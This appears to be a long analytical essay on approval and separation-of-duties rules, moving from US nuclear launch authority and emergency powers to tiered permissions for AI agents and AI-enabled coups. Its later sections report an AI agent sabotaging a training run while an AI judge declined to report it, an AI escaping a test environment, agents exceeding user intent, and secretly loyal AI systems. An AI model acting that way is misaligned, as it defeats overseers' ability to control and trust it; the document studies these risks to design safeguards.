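A large nuclear strike would rate 10 for harm, concentration and irreversibility, so it would need the strongest possible separation whether we add the ratings, multiply them or take the highest. Yet the US president alone may order one. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of this "sole authority", that the president doesn't have to consult anyone and can give the order even if every adviser in the room objects. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

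Below the president, nobody can act alone. The Pentagon's command centre checks the president's identity against a code on a card, then sends an encrypted order of about 150 characters. Land-based missiles are grouped in squadrons of 50, each with five launch crews of two officers. The officers compare the order with codes from a locked safe, and both members of a crew must turn their keys together to cast the crew's "vote". Two of the five votes are enough to launch the missiles. A submarine launch reportedly requires four people.

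This two-person rule is very good at stopping a rogue officer. If each officer independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to launch without an order, the chance that a squadron has two willing crews is about 1 in 10 million, and those crews would still lack the unlocking codes, which come with the order. But the rule barely restrains a president. If each officer has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a genuine order, the squadron still launches 99.4 per cent of the time. As Knight-Boyle points out, a launch could go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused.

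Officers must disobey an illegal order, but a launch crew in an underground bunker cannot know why the president ordered a launch. That leaves the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to judge whether the order is legal. General Robert Kehler, who used to hold that post, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order should ask for more information. He found it implausible that they would simply comply, but admitted that it was possible.

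Sole authority began partly as a restraint. Knight-Boyle writes that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive to bomb Japan, and she finds little sign that President Truman took part in issuing it. Truman took control in August, when he ordered the atomic bombings to stop. A 1948 policy then reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which gave one person the power to start a nuclear war as well as to prevent one.

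### The case for leaving it to the president

The main argument is that the president would have little time. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Analysts estimate that detection and the launch itself would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Land-based missiles are also in fixed silos that an enemy can target, so a president who waits may lose them.

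The Congressional Research Service notes that submarines might survive an attack and bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis, which weakens that argument. A president who waited would lose part of the arsenal but could still retaliate. The deadline also applies only when, in the political scientist Peter Feaver's phrase, the military wakes up the president. A president who initiates a first strike may face no deadline.

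A separate argument against requiring two people to agree to a launch is that it could weaken deterrence. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that deterrence depends on the expectation that US forces will retaliate as soon as the president gives a legal order. An enemy who knew that two people had to agree might gamble on killing one of them or on their disagreeing. This is a good reason to leave the rules for retaliation unchanged, but requiring a second person's agreement only for first strikes would affect deterrence less. It would still weaken threats to use nuclear weapons first in defence of an ally, an option the United States has deliberately never ruled out.

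Supporters of sole authority also appeal to civilian control. According to the opening statement at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (2017), no general, admiral or defence secretary can order a nuclear strike, because that decision belongs to an elected leader. This principle justifies keeping the decision away from generals, but it doesn't explain why a second elected civilian shouldn't have to agree.

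Deciding quickly is also dangerous. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* warns that a false alarm could push a president into "retaliating" against an attack that never happened. American warning systems have given false alarms several times. In 2018 an official in Hawaii pushed the wrong button and sent residents a missile warning, which the state took 38 minutes to correct by text message. The military knew at once that there was no missile, but Knight-Boyle asks how people would have reacted if the warning had come during a confrontation with a nuclear power.

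Officials have sometimes tried to add a second approver themselves. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, asked to be told about any such order. Officers would not have been obliged to follow either instruction. Such a check depends on subordinates breaking the chain of command, and officers who got used to doing that could also obstruct a president who was right.

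### Adding a second approver

Most of the bills in Congress concern first strikes. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would bar federal spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Congress Docket's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* lists no action on the House version since January 2025, when it went to two committees. Lieu's office acknowledged in *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional Approval* (2019) that an earlier version never got out of committee either.

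Representative Scott Peters proposed a less demanding rule in May 2025. With limited exceptions, the defence secretary would have to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*. Both bills are unlikely to pass. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, Congress adjourned at the end of September until after the midterm elections, and any bill it hasn't passed by early January will lapse.

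Other proposals differ mainly in whether the second person could block a launch. *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons*, a 2026 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, says the president should first consult congressional leaders or get their authorisation, except in a declared war or to defeat an imminent nuclear attack. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, an article in the National Security Law Journal, argues that consultation is too weak and that the vice president and the defence secretary should both have to agree.

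Knight-Boyle thinks simple two-person proposals fail. A defence secretary owes the job to the president, so is unlikely to be much of a check. Giving an unelected official a veto may be unconstitutional. If that official disagreed, was dead or could not be reached, the country might be unable to respond to an attack. Exceptions for an attack in progress create another problem, because officials would have to agree that one had begun.

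The vice president would avoid some of these difficulties, because the office is elected and the president can't dismiss its holder, though the two usually belong to the same party and may share advisers. Deputies could reduce the risk that nobody is available. If each of five officials independently had a 20 per cent chance of being out of reach, all five would be unavailable only about once in 3,000 times, though a single missile could kill them all. The line of succession would have to be fixed, or the president could pick whichever of the five was willing to approve an improper order.

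None of this removes the constitutional objection, which remains untested. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* summarises the lawyer Mary DeRosa's argument that a pre-emptive nuclear strike is the clearest case for requiring prior authorisation from Congress. Presidents have justified limited air strikes without such approval on the grounds that the strikes would be short and unlikely to escalate, but that would be hard to argue for even a small nuclear strike. The president's authority is much stronger in a war that Congress has already declared. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, told Knight-Boyle that there isn't much protection against a president who behaves erratically in a war.

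Another approach is to give the president more time to decide. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off high alert and end the option of launching them on warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off. He also argues that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and the side that finished first would have an incentive to fire first. This second objection is serious, but it concerns a crisis in which both sides can see each other preparing, whereas launching on a false warning could start a war that neither side was preparing for.

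Requiring a second approver for first strikes, while leaving retaliation to the president, therefore looks like the best of these options. It would apply where delay usually does the least harm, and it would guard against an unjustified first strike, the danger that existing safeguards do least to prevent. It would not help a president who had ten minutes to recognize a false alarm.

### Emergencies that become harder to renew

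Most emergencies allow more time than a missile attack, so the executive can act first and seek approval afterwards. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator", in which each renewal of emergency powers would need a larger majority than the last. The executive could act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months, and later extensions would last two months each. The table uses two weeks for the first stage and two months for the second.

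| Decision | Votes needed | The emergency can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration by the executive | None | 2 weeks |
| First extension | A majority | 2½ months |
| Second extension | 60% | 4½ months |
| Third extension | 70% | 6½ months |
| Each later extension | 80% | 2 months more |

After six and a half months, a group with just over a fifth of the votes could end the emergency. Ackerman argues that a government needs broad powers just after an attack, when nobody knows whether another is coming, but will be tempted to keep them. He would also let opposition parties control the committees that oversee the emergency, and would compensate innocent people the government had detained. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60 per cent.

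US law works almost the other way round. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president acting alone can declare an emergency and renew it every year. Congress can vote to end it, but the president can veto that decision, so in practice ending an emergency against the president's will takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell short of two-thirds. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since.

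The effect of Ackerman's thresholds depends on whether they apply to votes cast or to all seats in the legislature. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. In December 2016 it approved another by 288 to 32, which was 90 per cent of the votes cast but only half of the assembly's 577 seats. An 80 per cent rule would have ended the emergency if it had applied to all seats, but would otherwise have made no difference.

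The scheme can also end a state of emergency too early. A fifth of the legislators could demand favours in exchange for their consent, as Buchanan and Tullock's holdouts do, or block powers that the country still needs. The government would then have to persuade them or pass ordinary laws instead. That is often possible when the danger has already lasted half a year, but ordinary laws don't require escalating majorities, so a government could write its emergency powers into them and keep those powers indefinitely.

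### Whether anyone can check an executive in a crisis

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also legal scholars, think that schemes like Ackerman's misunderstand how crises work. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislators and judges defer to the executive because they are aware that they know less and act more slowly. Rules that a legislature wrote in calmer times don't help much, because frightened politicians will change or ignore them. Presidents are still restrained, but by elections, public opinion and the need for people to trust them.

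The war that the United States began against Iran in February 2026 is a recent test. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits military action without Congress's approval to 60 days, plus 30 if the president needs them to withdraw troops safely. In June both chambers voted to order the troops out, but *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) reports that the resolution did not have the force of law and the war went on. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reports that the Senate rejected another such resolution 50 to 49, after more than six months of war.

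This partly supports Posner and Vermeule. The law already contained an expiry date, the main feature of Ackerman's scheme, but the date did not end the war. The administration also notified Congress in July that military action had restarted, and at least one senator counted the 60 days from then, so an executive may be able to influence when the 60 days start. But deference doesn't explain the June votes, in which majorities in both chambers tried to stop the president. Those majorities failed because presidents of both parties have refused to accept that such a resolution binds them. An expiry date has more force if funding for the military action ends with it.

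Courts did better in December 2025, when the Supreme Court refused to let the president send National Guard troops into Chicago over the objections of Illinois. The judges had the facts in front of them and could act before the deployment went ahead. Courts are much slower to deal with detentions abroad. The first foreign prisoners arrived at Guantánamo Bay in 2002. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that a federal statute let them challenge their detention in American courts, and only in 2008 that they had a constitutional right to do so.

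Posner and Vermeule are persuasive about the first days of a crisis, but their argument is weaker after several months, when other people have had time to learn what the executive knows. The political restraints they rely on also take time to work. Senators may abandon an unpopular war before an election, but voters can't restrain a president who has already launched a nuclear strike.

### Easy to stop and hard to start

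Ackerman's scheme makes an emergency progressively easier to end. More generally, a system can let one party stop an action but require several to start or restart it. For example, any passenger can pull a train's emergency brake, but passengers can't decide when the train leaves. The rule makes sense if stopping keeps the choice open (has option value) while carrying on might do permanent harm.

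Letting any one person stop a process also causes more unnecessary stops. Suppose five operators watch a process, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a real danger and a 2 per cent chance of seeing one that isn't there. If any of them can stop the process, they catch 99 per cent of the dangers but make an unnecessary stop 9.6 per cent of the time. If three must agree, they catch only 68 per cent, but unnecessary stops almost disappear. With one real danger in every 100 runs, letting a single operator stop the process is better only if a missed danger does more than about 31 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop.

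The rule would fit nuclear weapons well until launch. A first strike could require two people to agree, and either of them could cancel it. Once a missile is in the air, nobody can recall or disarm it, so all the protection has to come before launch.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Shutting down a system can itself be dangerous, as it is with a power grid. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators concluded that the failure might not have spread if operators had disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time. Operators therefore need to be able to cut off one area quickly. But if one person could switch off the whole grid, that person, or anyone who stole their password, could cause the disaster they were supposed to prevent. In December 2015 attackers took control of equipment at three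 Ukrainian electricity companies and cut the power to about 225,000 customers by opening circuit breakers.

Hospitals face the same problem on a smaller scale. A nurse should not have to wait for a colleague before stopping an infusion pump that is giving a patient too much morphine, but turning off a ventilator can kill a patient within minutes. In May 2021 Ireland's health service switched off its whole computer network after discovering ransomware. The shutdown limited the attack, but hospitals had to cancel appointments and work on paper, and the service took about four months to restore its systems.

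The rule works better if it makes it easy to move the system to a safe state, which may not mean stopping it. A morphine pump is safe when it is off, but a patient on a ventilator needs a backup machine or a person pumping air by hand, so a nurse acting alone should be able to switch the patient to the backup but not end the treatment. If no safe state exists, the designer has to create one before giving anyone the power to stop the system alone. A hospital can let one person disconnect its network if it regularly practises working on paper, but probably not if it has never tried it.

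Designers can also limit how much one person can stop and for how long. A grid operator might be able to disconnect one district alone but need a colleague's agreement to disconnect a second. A lone technician might be able to isolate a hospital's network for 15 minutes, after which it would reconnect unless a doctor and a manager both agreed to keep it off. This applies Ackerman's escalator to stopping, since one person can act alone briefly but needs wider agreement to continue. The technician shouldn't be able to start a new 15 minutes as soon as the first ends, or the limit would be as easy to evade as a 60-day clock that restarts with each new notice.

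## Autonomous AI agents: which actions need a separate approver

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or making a payment, and other programs carry them out. A bank might use one to answer customers and move their money. The agent can act thousands of times an hour, so it would save little work if employees had to approve every action. The bank has to decide how much the agent may do before someone else must agree, as a hospital does when it lets a technician disconnect the network for only 15 minutes without approval.

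### The layers of an agent

The language model proposes an action, a policy component permits or refuses it, and an executor carries out permitted actions. A log records each step for a reviewer to examine later. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, calls these roles the planner, gate, executor and auditor. The rule-setting layer usually stays with people, who write the policy that the gate applies.

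Suppose a customer asks the agent to pay a builder $3,000. The model works out the amount, the account number and the date. The gate, a program with fixed rules, checks that the customer has authorized the agent to make payments and that the amount is within the limit. The executor sends the money, and the next morning an employee compares the log with the customer's message. The gate can stop a payment over the limit, but only the employee is likely to notice if the money went to the wrong builder.

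*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision to request an action from the authority to perform it. The paper says this separation is an enforceable security boundary only if the layers also have separate credentials, privileges and failure domains (groups of parts that fail together). If the model can use the executor's password, it can send money without going through the gate, just as either of two bank officers who know each other's passwords could make a payment alone.

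### Why an instruction to the model is not a separation

If the bank told the model to ask a person before making any payment over $1,000, instead of building a gate, the model would decide both what to propose and whether the rule applied. If it misread the amount or overlooked the rule, nothing else would stop the payment.

Jing tested how well such instructions work by telling three language models from different families to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78 per cent of the dangerous operations. One model permitted all of them, while the other two demanded confirmation even for some legitimate deletions. Repeated answers to the same case agreed only 49 to 71 per cent of the time, although Jing had chosen the setting that should make answers most repeatable.

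An instruction can still reduce the number of bad proposals that reach the gate. In Sah and Stiglitz's formula, it would lower the share of bad proposals without adding a reviewer.

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) compared three versions of a financial agent on 36 simulated transactions that it had no authority to make. With direct access to the payment system, the agent completed all 36. With checks inside the software that coordinated the agent, it completed 20, and with a separate authorising program it completed none. All three versions completed the eight legitimate transactions. The test used no live language model, and a mandatory rule will always block the cases it covers. The result of zero therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it is weak evidence of how much money a real bank would save.

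In Jing's September 2026 benchmark, the full separated system cut the attack success rate from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent but refused 11.1 per cent of harmless tasks. Customers might accept that refusal rate for large transfers but not for address changes, so a bank has a reason to check some actions more strictly than others.

### A graded scheme

Proposals published in 2026 use different labels but follow a similar pattern. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, would set limits according to the possible harm, the uncertainty about the action, how easily someone can undo it and how likely the institution is to notice a failure. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, requires every act that an agent performs alone to be authorised, audited and reversible. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*,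 would bar AI from some actions entirely. Combining these ideas gives four groups:

| Kind of action | Who checks it | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm and easy to undo | Nobody checks each action, but the log records it | Draft a reply to a customer |
| Moderate harm, and possible to undo for a while | A person reviews it afterwards, before the time runs out | Refund a $30 fee |
| Severe harm or hard to undo | A person approves it first | Send $50,000 to a new recipient |
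| Would free the agent from its other limits | Nobody can approve it, because only people may do it | Raise the agent's own payment limit |

The first three groups differ in severity and reversibility, and the fourth is separate because it concentrates control. An agent that can raise its own limit can give itself permission for almost everything else, so approving that one change would remove every later approval step.

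A bank may let an experienced clerk send $5,000 alone but require an approver for an equally accurate agent. DeBardeleben defends this difference on the grounds that a clerk has a job and a reputation to lose, which discourages misconduct in advance, while a company can only alter an agent or switch it off after something goes wrong. The bank is liable for the agent's mistakes, but it still has to set limits that apply before the money leaves. This argument is weaker for honest mistakes, which fear of dismissal does little to prevent. If the agent made fewer of them than the clerk, the bank might be justified in giving it a higher limit.

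Ease of reversal should count as a reason to let an agent act alone only if somebody is likely to discover a problem in time. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening the required accuracy or removing a diagnostic check. Someone could reverse either change in seconds, but if nobody notices it, researchers may rely on a false result for years.

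### A bank's agent worked through

Payments show how a bank could choose the threshold between the groups. Prior approval of a payment is worthwhile if

> A × p × u × d > c

where A is the amount, p is the chance that the payment is wrong, u is the share of a wrong payment that nobody can recover, d is the share of wrong payments that the approver stops, and c is the cost of approval, including the delay. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, 80 per cent of the money is unrecoverable once it reaches an outside recipient, the approver stops 80 per cent of wrong payments, and each approval costs $5. Approval is then worthwhile for payments above about $7,800.

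For transfers between a customer's own accounts, the bank might recover all but 2 per cent of the money, so the threshold for approval would be about $312,000. A single limit for all transfers would either waste approvers' time on internal ones or leave many outside payments unchecked.

A limit on each payment isn't enough, because an agent can repeat a mistake quickly. If a fault made the agent refund a $30 fee to 40,000 customers overnight, the bank would lose up to $1.2 million, although no single refund would have needed approval. The bank could let the agent refund up to $10,000 a day in total and require a person's approval to go beyond that.

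Shu and Wei make a similar point about rare mistakes. If each action has a probability p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss in N actions is

> 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake on each action and acts a million times a year, it has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake that year. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If one software fault can cause many of them at once, losses will come less often but in larger bursts.

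The agent should also need less approval to stop money from moving than to send it. It could freeze a card by itself after signs of theft, and only a person could unfreeze it. But freezing a company's account on payday could leave hundreds of people without wages, so an employee should have to confirm such a freeze within an hour or so.

The fourth group should contain only a few powers. The agent shouldn't be able to raise its own limits, give itself access to new systems, alter the log or choose who approves its requests. People can still do these things through an account the agent can't use.

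Gong and colleagues describe how to tie an approval to a particular payment. The agent submits the exact amount, recipient and payment route. A separate program checks these against the bank's policy and any approvals, then issues a single-use, time-limited authorisation for that payment only. The executor checks the authorisation again before sending the money. If the program can't verify something important, it refuses the payment or passes it to an eligible, independent person.

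Gong and colleagues leave it to people, not the program, to decide how much risk the bank should accept and what authority the agent should have. A named person stays responsible for the result. A record proving that someone approved a payment doesn't show whether they understood it.

### What official texts require

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that specify how many people must check a system's result. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14(5) will apply to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a security camera with a database. Organisations using it will not be allowed to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

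A false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, so the rule fits the claim that severe harm calls for stronger separation. But the two checkers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because both look at the same images and know that the system has reported a match. The Act's recitals also allow both checkers to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. IEC 61508, by contrast, requires an assessor from a separate organisation where a failure could kill very many people.

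The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match could do the most harm to the person identified in these areas, but delay may also do more harm when the police are looking for a kidnapped child.

Article 14(5) doesn't cover AI agents in general. The Act requires human oversight of other high-risk systems in proportion to their risk, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't require two people. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not agents that only make payments.

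Singapore's framework, published in January 2026 specifically for AI agents, is broader and weaker. Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks* describes it as voluntary. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists four areas: limiting an agent's powers in advance, holding people accountable through approval checkpoints, using technical controls, and informing and training users. IMDA, the regulator behind the framework, gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples of what should need human approval.

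Organisations have to define the checkpoints themselves, and the examples leave them wide discretion. Fintech News Singapore gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that need approval. Taken literally, this would require a person to approve even a $5 payment. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* reports that human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task. But complexity is a poor substitute for severity, because one short command may delete a customer database, and a low-stakes task such as planning a staff lunch may take many steps.

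The framework's most useful requirement may be that organisations regularly audit whether human oversight still works. Under Article 14 of the EU Act, overseers should be aware that they may rely too much on a system's output, but their awareness is harder to check than a record of the errors they caught.

Singapore may still change its approach. In October 2026, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous systems. A month later, a minister told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

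### Barring AI from irreversible decisions

Shu and Wei propose three limits. No AI system could make an irreversible decision or directly control a critical resource, such as a weapon, a computing cluster or a capital account. It also could not expand its own authority faster than a small fixed rate without outside approval. They claim to prove that these limits keep people in control even if nobody can show that the AI always behaves correctly.

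They measure a party's control as

> control = λ × ι × ρ × φ

where λ is how many decisions the party makes in a given time, ι is their average impact, ρ is the number of places where each takes effect, and φ is the share that can take effect without substantive reversal by someone else. According to their theorem, the three limits keep every AI system's control below a ceiling, and that ceiling is lower than the control of the most powerful human institution.

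The proof contains an argument that each limit restricts one or more of the four quantities for an AI system, followed by an assertion that people keep more control because they must authorise whatever the AI can't do. But it doesn't derive a minimum for human control, so it doesn't show that the ceiling is lower.

As a counterexample, suppose an AI system makes a million small, reversible decisions a day, each with an impact of 1 in one place, and nobody reverses any of them. Its control is 1,000,000. A board of directors makes ten irreversible decisions a day, each with an impact of 10,000, so its control is 100,000. The AI has ten times as much control by Shu and Wei's measure, even though all three limits can hold.

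The end of the proof narrows the claim to irreversible decisions, critical resources and self-expansion, which could be defended as the only things that matter. But the first limit already sets the AI's control over irreversible decisions to zero, so the conclusion that people have more control over them is little more than a restatement of the assumption.

The ceiling itself is also doubtful, because the third limit restricts only how fast an AI system's authority to expand can grow. Even slow growth will pass any ceiling if it continues for long enough. In Shu and Wei's model, the number of decisions also rises in every period while the system has computing power, and none of the three limits stops its owners from supplying more computing power.

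The limits could still be good rules without the theorem, because they set a minimum level of protection when an owner underrates a danger. But Shu and Wei define an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, so somebody has to decide what counts as large. One of their examples is selling valuable financial assets. Brokers already use software to sell a borrower's shares automatically when their value falls too far, because waiting for a person could increase the loss. If every customer account counted as a critical resource, the second limit would even stop the bank's agent from paying the builder.

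### Calculating how much to delegate

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how much work to give an agent instead of listing forbidden actions. The aim is to meet a quality target with as little oversight as possible. For each kind of task, the formula is

> α = k × σ × √(σ(1 − σ))

where σ is the share of tasks that the agent gets right before anyone corrects it, and α is the share of the work to delegate under oversight, up to a maximum based on the agent's record. The number k is the same for all tasks and is just large enough for the average of α × σ to reach the quality target. The square root measures uncertainty, which is greatest when the agent is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong.

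Strangely, the formula delegates less where the agent is right 99 per cent of the time than where it is right half the time. Delegation peaks at 75 per cent accuracy, and at 99 per cent it is only about 30 per cent of that peak. Azevedo attributes this to reviewers seldom finding errors in very good work. That is a sensible reason to move reviewers elsewhere, but a bank would usually want to delegate more of the work that its agent does almost perfectly.

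Another of Azevedo's formulas is more useful. If reviewers catch a share c of the errors they see, the share of the agent's work that they must review is at least

> (target − σ) / [(1 − σ) × c]

Suppose the bank's agent gets 98 per cent of payments right and the target is 99.5 per cent. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of errors have to check 83 per cent of payments. If they catch only 75 per cent, they have to check every payment, and if they catch fewer than that, the bank can't reach the target without a better agent or better reviewers.

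Azevedo also warns against judging an agent by its corrected work. If an agent is right 67 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 70 per cent of its errors, customers receive correct work 90 per cent of the time. A manager who sees only the 90 per cent may decide that the agent no longer needs reviewers, and then the share of correct work will fall to 67 per cent. Recording the agent's accuracy before correction prevents this mistake.

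Neither formula has a term for severity or reversibility, so a misspelt greeting and a million dollars sent to a stranger each count as one error. The bank could set a higher target for large payments, but the important judgement would then be how high to set it, which the formula doesn't determine.

The theory also assumes that the parts of the system make errors independently, given the inputs they receive. If reviewers tend to miss the same errors, more errors will get past them than the theory predicts.

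Azevedo acknowledges that hidden faults shared between components would weaken the analysis, and one simulation shows how an average can hide them. Making two branches of a workflow depend on the same source reduced average quality by less than 1 per cent, but when that source failed, quality at the point where the branches met dropped by 29 per cent. The second figure should matter more to a bank that fears a rare disaster. Azevedo tested the theory only on simulations and a reconstructed software project, so the numbers are a poor basis for setting a real bank's limits.

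### Approval in name only

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people see too many requests and stop paying attention. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many users approved without reading them. No reliable public figure for that seems to exist.

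An employee who sees 200 payment requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is wrong, will see a bad one about once a working week. If boredom from checking so many correct requests means the employee stops only 20 per cent of wrong payments instead of 80 per cent, the earlier calculation would justify approval only for payments above about $31,000. It would usually be better to send the employee fewer requests and plant a faulty one now and then. The planted requests would also give the bank the evidence for an audit.

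Anthropic instead let users have another AI model judge many of the requests. On ordinary work, this checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of actions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Someone who approved 93 per cent of requests without looking would on average miss 93 per cent of the bad ones, so the checker may be a large improvement on a tired person. But a miss rate of about one in six is still too high for actions that could empty an account.

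A person who reads every request may still have little control over the outcome. In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) point out that an agent can influence a decision by choosing which options to show and how to describe them. Suppose a bank offers 50 funds, ten of which have high fees, and its agent shows a customer only three of those ten. Whichever one the customer picks will have high fees, whereas a random pick from the full list would have high fees only 20 per cent of the time.

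De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, of the Spanish bank Santander, propose having a separate system produce the options and always allowing no action as a result. In simulated financial cases, their design limited the agent's influence, but some options still came up disproportionately often. A simpler precaution would be to let approvers see the full list and the original documents whenever they want.

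A different AI model is a less independent approver than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger, more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Together with the high correlation Li and Hai measured, this suggests that a bank can't get an independent approver just by buying a model from another supplier.

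An AI agent and its reviewer can also share an inclination. DeBardeleben describes simulations by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report it. The cases were staged, so they don't show how often this would happen at a bank. DeBardeleben recommends giving the reviewer a different task and different information as well as a different model. For example, the bank's reviewer could see the customer's original message and the recipient's payment history but not the agent's argument for the payment.

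Technical isolation can also fail. DeBardeleben recounts that in July 2026, an AI under evaluation escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A separation that works at first may also weaken as people get used to the agent. Shu and Wei describe how an organisation might automate recommendations, then low-risk actions, then exceptions, with a clear saving at each step. If the bank doubles a $1,000 limit every quarter because nothing has gone wrong, the limit will be $16,000 after a year. But a year without a rare mistake is weak evidence that the agent won't make one. By then the bank may have dismissed the employees who used to handle payments, so returning the work to people would be slow and expensive.

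DeBardeleben would have auditors review the whole sequence of changes as well as the latest action. The bank could also treat raising the agent's limit as a separate decision, and choose who must approve the increase by considering every payment it would newly allow the agent to make alone.

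## Control over AI developers and their most capable systems

A bank can limit what its AI agent does, but the company that trained the agent's model decides how the model behaves. If a few people at that company could secretly change the model, they could influence every bank, ministry and army that used it. Approving the agent's actions one at a time offers little protection against people who control the model that proposes them.

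### Why a coup needs other people

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize control of a country. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and workers.
2. Some of those people may refuse an illegal or unethical order, which makes seizing power harder.
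3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work.
4. Whoever controls the AI could make it obey them, either openly or in secret.
5. A small group could therefore seize power without persuading many other people to help.

Madison wanted rival officials to check one another, but soldiers and clerks who can refuse an order also check the person giving it. Nobody designed this check, and few laws protect it. Automation could remove it even if every court and parliament kept its formal powers.

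Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, that chance rises to 33 per cent. Training the AI to refuse some orders gives less protection than independent commanders who refuse equally often, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. If 20 copies each have an 80 per cent chance of obeying but always make the same choice, the chance that all 20 obey is 80 per cent.

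The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, makes a similar argument about the US presidency. No president can supervise all of the federal government's millions of employees, so in practice they have a good deal of freedom. An AI system could apply the president's preferences to decisions throughout the executive branch. He gives the example of a military video-analysis project in which 20 people using AI do work that used to take 2,000. If each person had a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing an illegal use of the project, the chance of at least one person exposing it would be 86 per cent with 2,000 people and 2 per cent with 20.

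Rozenshtein thinks existing tools, or those likely within a few years, are enough for this, while Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as cyberattacks and weapons design. Rozenshtein's argument therefore applies sooner, but to a less extreme outcome, since a president who has automated an agency's paperwork still depends on human soldiers.

### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

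One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. For example, a head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and the developers might never settle whether the robots should put those orders or the law first.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. If AI systems had replaced a company's engineers, its chief executive could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army could eventually buy a system that had it.

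The remaining factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. They might use it to plan a takeover or break into military systems. They could also use it to hide loyalties that auditors with weaker tools would miss, so the three factors make one another worse.

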